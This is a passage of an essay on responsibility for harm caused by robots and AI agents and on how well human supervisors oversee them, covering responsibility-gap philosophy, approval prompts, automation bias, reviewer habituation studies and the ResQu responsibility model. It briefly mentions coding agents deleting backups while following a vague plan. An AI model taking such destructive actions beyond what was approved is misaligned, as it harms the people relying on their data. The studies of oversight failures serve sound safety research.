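To blame the programmer or the integrator for an accident, an investigator needs to find something else that one of them did or failed to do. For example, tests may have shown that oily brackets slip one time in five, and the integrator left this out of the handbook. Or a falling bracket may have hit someone standing where there should have been a fence. In such cases, whoever had the duty to plan is also to blame for the particular harm, because a gap in the plan allowed it to happen. But the integrator is at fault for the missing fence, not for the failed grip,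 which was one of the 40 that everybody expected.

So Matthias's footnote is right about blame for a failed grip but wrong about the builder's wider responsibility. He nearly concedes this in another footnote, which says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls that "a different point", but failing to warn properly about a system's dangers is most of what a programmer or an integrator can be held responsible for.

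Whether a builder can foresee a particular failure or only a failure rate also depends partly on effort. If she sorts the test results by part and lighting, she might replace the single figure of 4% with 1% for dry brackets and 20% for oily ones. With enough detail, she may know that the next pick will probably fail. The warehouse manager's case falls in between, because he could not tell which carton would slip but had reason to expect more slips with the new film. Finer testing takes time and money, so whoever decided to stop can be asked why they stopped there.

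Søgaard and Stamatiou doubt that anyone can sort a model's errors in this way. They call an event foreseeable if most people would consider it highly probable under current conditions. By that definition, no single failure at a 4% rate is foreseeable, although at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is practically certain. They argue that because nobody can separate a network's foreseeable errors from its unforeseeable ones, developers must be responsible for all of them or for none. That conclusion is too strong, because even though the sorting is imperfect, a programmer who has seen the results for oily brackets knows something about where the errors will fall. People can also be careless about unlikely events, as when someone blocks a fire exit.

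### Harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented

Suppose the integrator measured the failure rates, built the fence, checked the containers and warned the factory, and a bracket still breaks someone's wrist. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves a gap in responsibility.

Daniel Tigard thinks there is no responsibility gap. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises Tigard's argument as two possibilities, neither of which leaves a gap. If responsibility for the harm can be traced to a human, that person can be held responsible. If it cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target either, then the demand to hold someone responsible is mistaken.

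Tigard's argument is logically sound, but it succeeds partly because of how it defines a responsibility gap. People who believe in such gaps usually mean this mismatch between a demand for blame and the lack of anyone who deserves it. The demand has practical effects even when it is mistaken. A company under pressure to name someone may choose the nearest employee, who is then in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Tigard's argument gives that employee a good defence, but the company is still under pressure to name someone.

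Peter Königs, as Søgaard and Stamatiou report, holds that responsibility gaps arise only when the harm did not result from carelessness or malice. By this standard, the warehouse accident involves no gap, since the manager carelessly skipped the test of the new cartons. A builder who released a model without measuring its failure rate could not claim a gap either. This standard seems right for industry, where the idea of a gap could otherwise become an excuse for poor testing. An investigator should look for negligence first and conclude that there is a gap only if there was none.

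Other critics point out that people are unpredictable too. A human packer sometimes puts a bracket in the wrong slot, and her manager cannot predict when. Søgaard and Stamatiou conclude that the difficulty comes from the classical notion of responsibility, not from neural networks. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant agree in *Find the Gap* that gaps in knowledge and control are routine among humans. They see responsibility as a flexible set of social practices, justified partly because holding people responsible helps make them more responsible.

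The comparison with the packer is only partly convincing, because the robot's model can't explain what it was doing in a way that makes it answerable, as the packer can. But Vallor and Vierkant's point still gives the factory a reason to question the programmer after a blameless accident. The programmer may learn something from having to explain her choice of tests, and the next version may drop fewer brackets.

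### Finding the right person

Sven Nyholm objects to an earlier step in Matthias's argument. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), he argues that unpredictability and a lack of direct control do not remove responsibility. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even though they could not predict it. A responsibility gap would arise only if the machine acted independently of people, which most machines do not.

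Nyholm compares a robot to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery, supervises it and can take over, so the adult is responsible. Similarly, people set a robot's goals, watch its performance, and stop or update it if they are dissatisfied. Nyholm therefore sees the robot as a junior partner in a collaboration that humans manage.

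This makes it more plausible that somebody is responsible but does not settle who. Nyholm suggests asking who can start, take over or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands at least broadly how it works. In a cell like the one in the Mercedes-Benz trial, the answers would probably be different people. A shift supervisor could stop the robot, the production manager would decide which parts it packs, and the developer's engineers would understand the model best but see the least of the factory floor. Nyholm calls the choice among the humans very difficult and leaves it open.

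His critics focus on the word "collaboration". Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that current AI acts under supervision but denies that using it is a form of acting together. This makes little difference to a programmer's responsibility, because people answer for how they use tools as well as how they manage subordinates. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, argues that worries about gaps are still justified when several people are involved without any obvious collaboration. This objection matters more in practice, because the integrator, the factory and the AI company may have separate contracts and aims, and their engineers may never have met.

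Helen Nissenbaum had described much of this problem in 1996, before most companies used machine learning. She identified four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers, and all of them apply to today's systems:

- **Many hands:** The people whose actions came just before the harm are often not the people who made the important decisions.
- **Bugs:** If everyone regards software errors as inevitable, nobody seems to be at fault for a particular one. A published failure rate can have the same effect if a company uses it as an excuse instead of a reason to build a fence.
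- **Blaming the computer:** People point to the machine as the cause and stop asking. Medsker and Virmani make the same complaint about calling a failure "autonomous behaviour", which sounds like an explanation but identifies nobody.
- **Ownership without liability:** Companies claim the rights of owners over their software while refusing responsibility for what it does.

Matthias thinks nobody has enough control, whereas Nissenbaum thinks there are often people who could answer, but organisations and habits make them hard to find or excuse them. Organisations can address the problem Nissenbaum describes. In the case of the deleted backups, for example, a record of who granted each agent its permissions, and who knew that both agents were working on the same system, would identify people to question even though neither agent's action looked wrong.

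The two problems also need different remedies, which is the main reason to separate them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot understand or explain what the system did, and a public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain such decisions to citizens. An active responsibility gap exists when engineers and others do not know their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out.

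The accident with the bracket was nobody's fault, so it may leave a culpability gap that paperwork would not close, but it need not leave an active responsibility gap, because the integrator knew what to guard against and had the means to do it. A company can also close one gap without closing the others. With better logs, it might learn which image the model misread and still have nobody to blame. Naming a programmer as "responsible" on a form would not help her explain the model.

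Programmers and integrators can do most about active responsibility, since it concerns what they do before anyone gets hurt. But they need information from the site to keep fulfilling it. Matthias observed that an autonomous agent works out of its creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault only much later. An integrator who measured a 4% failure rate in the spring will not know that it has risen to 9% by the autumn unless someone at the factory counts and reports the failures.

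## What a supervisor must be able to do, and how well people do it

In a factory, the shift supervisor is usually best placed to count a robot's failed grips. Companies often also give her the harder job of stopping the robot before a failure hurts someone. To do that, she has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it means, decide what to do, and act in time. An engineer who approves a coding agent's changes goes through the same steps.

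Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for supervising an AI system effectively:

- Causal power: she can do something that changes what the system does or what comes of it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it through, which also requires her to be able to stay attentive.
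- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests, such as keeping the line running.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective supervisor is therefore a morally responsible person who also wants to do the job properly. If this is right, a company can't make up for a supervisor's poor view of the machine by holding her more strictly to account, because without an adequate view she can't supervise effectively and it isn't fair to blame her.

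### What each step requires

To notice a fault, a supervisor needs some sign of it and must be paying attention when it appears. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. They count this as a lack of self-control, though the design of the job causes it, rather than a weakness of character. A busy screen can also make supervisors miss things. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents that operate websites. Eight participants described switching between a panel with the agent's written plan and another with its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

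Supervisors cannot understand what they are approving when the prompt does not show what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. Some products show a preview of the changes or an outline plan when a person approves file edits or whole plans, but not when they approve individual commands.

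A supervisor who understands the problem still needs a real choice and a reason to make it well. She may have to write a report each time she stops the line but not when she lets it run. Sterz and colleagues warn that such a rule can discourage people from overriding a system if they doubt they could justify it afterwards. Deadlines have a similar effect. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". Lacking a choice also changes how people see their part in an accident. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

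Finally, the supervisor needs a working control and enough time to use it. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a pseudo-option, because it only seems to let her intervene. A working button can be nearly as useless if the machine acts before she can press it.

### How far the arm travels

Suppose the supervisor takes 1 second to see a problem and press the button, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. As a cautious assumption, let the arm keep its full speed until the moment it halts:

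distance = speed × (reaction time + stopping time)

At 250 mm/s, the arm travels 250 × 1.3 = 325 mm, slightly more than the length of a sheet of A4 paper. At 2 m/s, it travels 2.6 m, so the movement that alarmed her is probably over. If the arm instead slows evenly during the 0.3 seconds, the distances fall to about 288 mm and 2.3 m. At the higher speed, the arm covers 2 of those 2.3 metres before the brakes engage, so better brakes would hardly help.

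One second is also a generous assumption, because it requires a supervisor who is watching the cell with a hand near the button. If she glances over every 20 seconds while doing other work, a fault at a random moment would last 10 seconds on average before she looked up, long enough for a continuously moving arm to travel 20 m. She might prevent a second dropped carton, but only a fence or a sensor could protect someone from the first. This is a good reason for the Machinery Regulation's rule that emergency stops may only back up other safeguards.

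A machine can also warn its supervisor too late. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its software had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Chiodo and colleagues, but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before. The driver had been looking down, so inattention also played a part, but a warning at first detection would have left more than five seconds to look up and brake.

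With an approval prompt, the action waits until the person answers, so acting in time is easy. The hard part is then noticing and understanding a problem, and a queue of other requests can put the person under time pressure again.

### Questions that can change the result

The distinction that Chiodo and colleagues draw between trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction helps explain why some supervisors have so little to do. It is based on the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. Chiodo and colleagues call a question "real" only if different answers can lead to different results. The ability to stop the process doesn't count, because stopping it produces no result.

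In trivial monitoring, the person has no real question to answer, as when the route planner offers a single route, and the machine's output depends only on its input, x. In endpoint action, the machine turns the input into one real question, q(x), and the person's answer, h(q(x)), is the final output. In involved interaction, the person answers more than one real question, possibly with no fixed limit, and each answer can affect what the machine does next.

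Under this definition, some arrangements only look like close supervision. If an agent stops 50 times to ask "Shall I continue?" and the engineer can only say yes or no, none of these is a real question, and the engineer is still doing trivial monitoring.

Trivial monitoring and endpoint action tend to fail in different ways. With trivial monitoring, the passive role encourages fatigue and a habit of trusting the machine, and a junior employee may not dare to halt an expensive process. Managers may also overestimate how closely anyone is checking. With endpoint action, the outcome depends on one judgement. If a robot cell gives the supervisor three ways to clear a jam but doesn't tell her that a colleague is behind the guard, no later step will catch her mistake. She may also have to choose without enough time to think.

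Chiodo and colleagues generally favour involved interaction, but long exchanges are tiring and small biases can build up over many decisions. The machine may also adapt to the person in ways nobody intended. People can easily mistake many exchanges for a lot of influence, when the answers may barely alter the result.

We can learn little from the mathematics about what people can manage. Answering 20 fixed yes-or-no questions is formally equivalent to making one final choice from a list of every combination of answers, but that list would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries, which nobody could read. Chiodo and colleagues make this point, and they list fatigue, poor training and unrealistic expectations among the ways such arrangements fail. They identified these failures through consultations with start-ups and earlier research, so their list is a useful guide to what can go wrong but does not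 show how often it does.

### What psychologists already knew

Researchers studied people watching machines long before AI agents existed. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, recounts two classic experiments. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch continuously for rare signals, and their detection rate fell steeply within the first half hour. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that occasionally failed to issue a warning. Those participants missed 41% of the events the aid failed to flag, while participants without the aid missed 3% of them.

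Skitka's result is a standard example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The 41% suggests that many people stopped checking their other instruments. It does not mean that the aid made people worse overall, because the aid may have helped whenever it worked. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a machine is reliable. But if nothing bad happens for a while, this can become what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call "learned carelessness".

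In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem, which she called an irony of automation. The more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state. But they still have to take over when it fails, often in the most difficult situations.

### How people review agents' work

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands. This rate alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. To find out whether users are paying attention, someone has to test them with commands they should refuse.

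Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked in a test environment and did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check that uses a classifier to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

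People caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so adding all the human reviewers to the automatic check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is a problem for companies that treat a person's approval as an independent second barrier.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may look harder when a mistake could destroy their own work. Anthropic sells the tool and wanted to make the automatic check its default. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the study in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests for confirmation tire people out, but notes that the check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance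 to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. This moved many users from in the loop to on the loop unless they chose otherwise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Because they will have fewer prompts to read, they should catch more dangerous commands than the testers who had already seen 50, but even the testers who met the dangerous command early usually approved it.

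*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over months as they reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects, and analysed 11,429 of their reviews. It divided each person's reviews into ten chronological stages. Between the first and last stages, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months of 2025.

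Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably getting used to the agents and inspecting their code less. The comparison with human-written changes suggests that reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall. But the agents also received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that the code had improved and therefore earned more approvals and needed fewer comments. The open-source reviewers also approved far fewer requests than Claude Code users do, which suggests that people may be more willing to reject a finished change than a single command.

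### Faults that nobody points out

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in code, so they could tell whether reviewers had missed any. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it was wrong, failed the automated tests and included a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it was wrong but passed the tests. The instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

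Participants readily noticed failures that showed up in the tests, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five. A company would therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent longer on tasks where they caught the fault, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the fault rather than finding it.

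Participants also improved, resolving 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Alertness after an obvious failure faded quickly. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after one correct task in between. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

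### Whether supervising weakens the supervisor

Tiredness can pass with a break, but lost skill is harder to recover. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of agents damages the abilities that supervising them requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument extends Bainbridge's:

1. An agent takes over work that a person used to do, so the person gets less practice at finding evidence and solving problems.
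2. The person's skills fade, and people who are new to the work may never acquire them.
3. The person also loses track of what the agent is doing, because it produces more plans, actions and explanations than anyone can follow.
4. The rare faults that still need a person require exactly these skills and this awareness, so supervision weakens as agents become more capable.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Later supervisors would then find it even harder to spot errors.

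The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support the claim that skill helps people catch faults. Their participants who often delegated work to agents did no worse than the others, but a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect. Fatigue or habit, without any loss of skill, could explain both the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment and the rising approval rate in open-source projects. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting harm mainly on research into other kinds of automation, people's own reports, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is quite different from supervising a robot or an agent. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not measure it.

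They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as it works. They partly accept that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. They also reply to those who expect better-aligned AI to make supervision unnecessary that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that training on approvals from inattentive people could make matters worse.

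Their remedies fall into six groups, some for the developers of agents and some for the companies that use them:

| Remedy | What it could look like at work |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | A reviewer records her own judgement before seeing the agent's, or says what evidence would change her mind before approving a risky step |
| Decision design | The agent acts alone within set limits, presents related changes together, and leaves routine checks to software |
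| Behavioural monitoring | The company tracks review times and rates of disagreement, and plants known errors to see who catches them |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the underlying work without AI and practise spotting errors and their own fatigue |
| Workload and scheduling | Supervisors take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long watches |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, do not benefit from approving, and have no output targets that punish careful checking |

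Planted errors look especially useful, because they measure whether supervision works and give supervisors the feedback that may have helped Dissanayake and colleagues' participants. Alertness faded quickly in that study, so a company would probably have to plant errors fairly often. It would also have to keep planted errors from ever reaching a live system.

Monitoring the reviewers is riskier. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. People also learn to satisfy a measure, so a reviewer whose review times are tracked can leave the window open while doing something else. Measures of activity could even reward the wrong people. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they caught a silent fault, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. They may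 have spent the extra time reading and thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues do not test the six groups of remedies together, and they cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A company that adopts the remedies should expect complaints and slower work.

### Experienced users supervise differently

Some evidence supports a more hopeful view of what happens as people gain experience. In the study of agent autonomy described earlier, Anthropic found that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Not every interruption caught a mistake. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success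 rate on their hardest tasks doubled. For them, intervening less often may have been the right response to a better tool.

To learn what this different kind of supervision involves, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and asked them to draw their workflows. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's older model, developed for systems such as autopilots and industrial robots, had five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. For coding agents, Park and colleagues identified seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update reusable materials such as written instructions. In online discussions they also studied, developers described putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the checking, and turning repeated corrections into standing rules.

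Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of decisions about what to do but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. When a session ran into trouble, users it rated as experts in the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. People also seem more critical of plans than of commands. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands.

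People often correct finished work, too. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its output, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure, in about 46%. Across all the agents, only 59% of the code they wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so people had to find most of the problems themselves.

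But they mainly seem to find visible problems. Users pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code as in other sessions. Yet an automated scanner found that the code saved from these mostly agent-written sessions introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but security vulnerabilities can be hard to notice because a program that has them can still run normally.

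Human supervision also improved results in the study of agents that operate websites, mostly because people stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll down and read a whole page. They didn't need to understand the cause. A factory supervisor can do the same if a false alarm delays work by only a few minutes and her manager doesn't blame her for it.

For coding agents, the better results with plans and visible failures suggest that people should approve the goal and the limits, while automatic checks cover most individual commands. The plan then needs to be more explicit, because Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. An engineer can carefully read and approve a plan that lists only "free up disk space" without learning that the agent will delete the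 backups.

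## How much of the outcome a supervisor decides

An engineer who approves nearly every plan an agent proposes makes the final decision but may have little effect on what happens. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to quantify that effect. They define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the outcome that the machine does not already determine. They treat it as a matter of degree, whereas Porter and colleagues ask only whether someone was a cause of the harm.

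### From uncertainty to a share

The model uses entropy, which measures how uncertain someone would be about a result before seeing it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits, because anyone could nearly always guess the result, and a certain result has none. If the possible results have probabilities p, then:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Let Y be the machine's recommendation and Z the action that follows. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action for someone who has not seen the recommendation. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once they have seen it. The model attributes this remainder to the person:

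human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The share ranges from 0, when anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the action every time, to 1, when knowing the recommendation would not help predict the action at all.

Suppose an AI system checks machined parts, recommending "release" for 90% of them and "hold" for 10%. An inspector makes the final decision and signs for each part. In her first month, she follows "release" 98% of the time and "hold" 90% of the time. She therefore releases 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.892 of the parts and holds the other 0.108, so:

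H(Z) = −0.892 log₂ 0.892 − 0.108 log₂ 0.108 = 0.494 bits

A year later, she follows "release" 99.9% of the time and "hold" 99% of the time. The same steps give:

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of parts released | 0.892 | 0.9001 |
| H(Z) | 0.494 | 0.469 |
| Uncertainty left after "release" | 0.141 | 0.0114 |
| Uncertainty left after "hold" | 0.469 | 0.0808 |
| Average uncertainty left | 0.9 × 0.141 + 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.174 | 0.9 × 0.0114 + 0.1 × 0.0808 = 0.0183 |
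| Human share | 0.174 / 0.494 = 0.35 | 0.0183 / 0.469 = 0.04 |

Her duties and her signature are the same as before, but her share has fallen from about 35% to 4%.

The share of the outcome the supervisor decides differs from the rate at which she overrules the machine. In the first month, she overruled it on only 28 parts in every 1,000. But about nine parts in ten go out anyway, so there is little uncertainty about the outcome, and those 28 decisions accounted for a good deal of it. A year later, she overruled it on about two parts in 1,000.

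### When the machine is better than the person

Douer and Meyer calculated what share of the outcome a perfectly rational person would decide when working with machines of different ability. Their example was a weapon system that identifies targets, but the same mathematics applies to telling sound parts from defective ones. If the person and the machine's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, the human share depends mainly on how well the person and the machine can each tell the two apart. It falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the person, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. When their abilities are equal, the human share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, since a poor machine gives the person little extra information.

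A rational person also relies less on an excellent machine if its designers had priorities different from their own. With a machine three times as good as the person, the human share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the person and the machine used very different thresholds for raising an alarm. A factory supervisor who fears a recall might reasonably overrule a machine whose supplier mainly wanted to avoid false alarms.

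In this model, a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share, because both have the same information and the same choice of whether the action goes ahead. But the model ignores time. A supervisor who sees a fault after the robot arm has travelled two metres does not have the same choice as someone who must approve the movement before it starts.

People gave themselves a larger share than is optimal under the model. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to play factory inspectors. The students judged whether each item was defective from the height of a rectangle and a red or green signal from an automated aid. They gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a sound item and two for accepting a defective one. Each student worked with two aids, one 87% accurate and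 the other 69%. Half the students did an easy version of the task, in which their own ability matched the better aid's, and half did a hard version, in which it matched the weaker aid's.

| Student's ability | Aid's ability | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The large gap is in the second row. Students with the hard task overruled the good aid so often that they did worse than they would have by copying it. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it means a factory could get better results by giving such inspectors less influence.

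A second experiment with 30 students produced the same gap, with a measured share of 43% against a prediction of 12%. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98. The model therefore ranks the conditions well, but its estimate of the share can be far off. Whenever a weak inspector had a good aid, the measured share was more than three times the prediction.

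The students' ratings of their own contribution also followed the measured share closely, with a correlation of 0.94. On a seven-point scale, students with the hard task rated their contribution at 2.5 with the good aid and 4.3 with the poor one. Their opinion of the aid affected these ratings more than their actual contribution did.

Douer and Meyer call these ratings "subjective responsibility", but the questions were about how much the students had relied on the aid. Another question was whether a human using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process", and the same group's average answer for the good aid was 4.3. Douer and Meyer rescaled the answers before comparing them and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. The original scores could also mean that people can think someone contributed little and still consider them responsible.

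People who only watch seem to notice the machine's influence less. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), one student in each of 30 pairs did the hard version of the task while the other watched. The workers' measured share was 81% with the poor aid and 49% with the good one. Workers rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor aid and 2.5 with the good one, while observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, a smaller difference. A manager who watches an inspector may also underestimate how much a good machine has reduced the inspector's part in the result.

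### Influence is not judgement

An inspector who ignores the machine and tosses a coin for each part has a share of 1. The recommendation does not help predict the coin, so H(Z|Y) and H(Z) are both 1 bit. An inspector who does the opposite of every recommendation has a share of 0, even though she reverses every result, because her actions are perfectly predictable from the recommendations.

These odd cases arise because the formula does not include whether the part was defective. The inspector's share would be 0.35 whether she was right in all 28 decisions in which she overruled the machine or wrong in all of them. The formula also leaves out how much a mistake matters. A year later, one of the two parts on which she overrules the machine could be a cracked brake disc that would have killed someone.

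A supervisor can also have a low share because they independently reach the same conclusions as the machine. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the person's and the machine's information as drawn from a common pool of clues, so much of it may overlap. An inspector who measures every part and usually agrees with the machine can have the same low share as one who copies it, although the difference between them would become obvious if the machine broke down.

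A low share may even be a good sign for a supervisor on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer has to be able to intervene without taking part in every decision, and that rubber-stamping a machine's output is not meaningful oversight. A good supervisor of a reliable machine would rarely need to step in, so her share would be close to zero, though a supervisor who was asleep would also have a share of zero.

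The formula is harder to apply to a coding agent. If the agent recommends approval for every change it submits, Y never varies and knowing it removes no uncertainty. A reviewer who rejects three changes in 100 therefore has a share of 1. The full version of the model avoids this by including everything the machine observed and calculated, as well as its final recommendation. But few companies could estimate the probabilities this requires for thousands of different code changes.

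Even for simple inspections, the model assumes that the probabilities are known and that people's behaviour is stable. Anthropic's test and Yu and colleagues' study suggest that reviewers of AI agents' work become more lenient over time. If the inspector behaved every morning as she did in her first month and every afternoon as she did in the later period, the share calculated from the whole day's log would be 0.22, which would match neither the morning nor the afternoon. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times, but that leaves less data for each estimate. At the later rates, she would have about a one in seven chance of never overruling the machine in 1,000 parts, and the share calculated from the log would then be exactly zero.

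### The milk that went down the drain

The average share is most likely to mislead when someone uses it to judge a single accident. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) calculates this share for the control room of an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk container is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. The factory's 30 containers produce about 3,900 of these alerts a month, of which about one is false. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to check first takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels if the alert was right.

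The operators estimated that, 90% of the time, they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. But even when an operator thinks there is still milk inside, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. Flushing then costs about 11 shekels on average, compared with about 748 for checking. Always obeying the alert is the cheapest policy, and an operator who does so has a share of zero in the outcome.

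Douer and colleagues then described an accident to five employees. On a busy morning, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator assigned him little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held him fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed. In another version, the operator climbed up to check and found that the alert was correct. Three of the five still held him responsible for the cost of the delay. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five answers are only anecdotal, but an operator could fairly complain about a workplace that blames him both for obeying an alert and for stopping to check it.

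They conclude that managers may blame operators unfairly for trusting a reliable machine. This is a fair warning, but the average leaves out that the shift supervisor had filled that container only half an hour before the accident, and a full container normally lasts about four hours. The calculation also allowed the operator only two choices, to flush or to climb. The shift supervisor pointed out that the operator could have called to ask, which would have been much easier than climbing.

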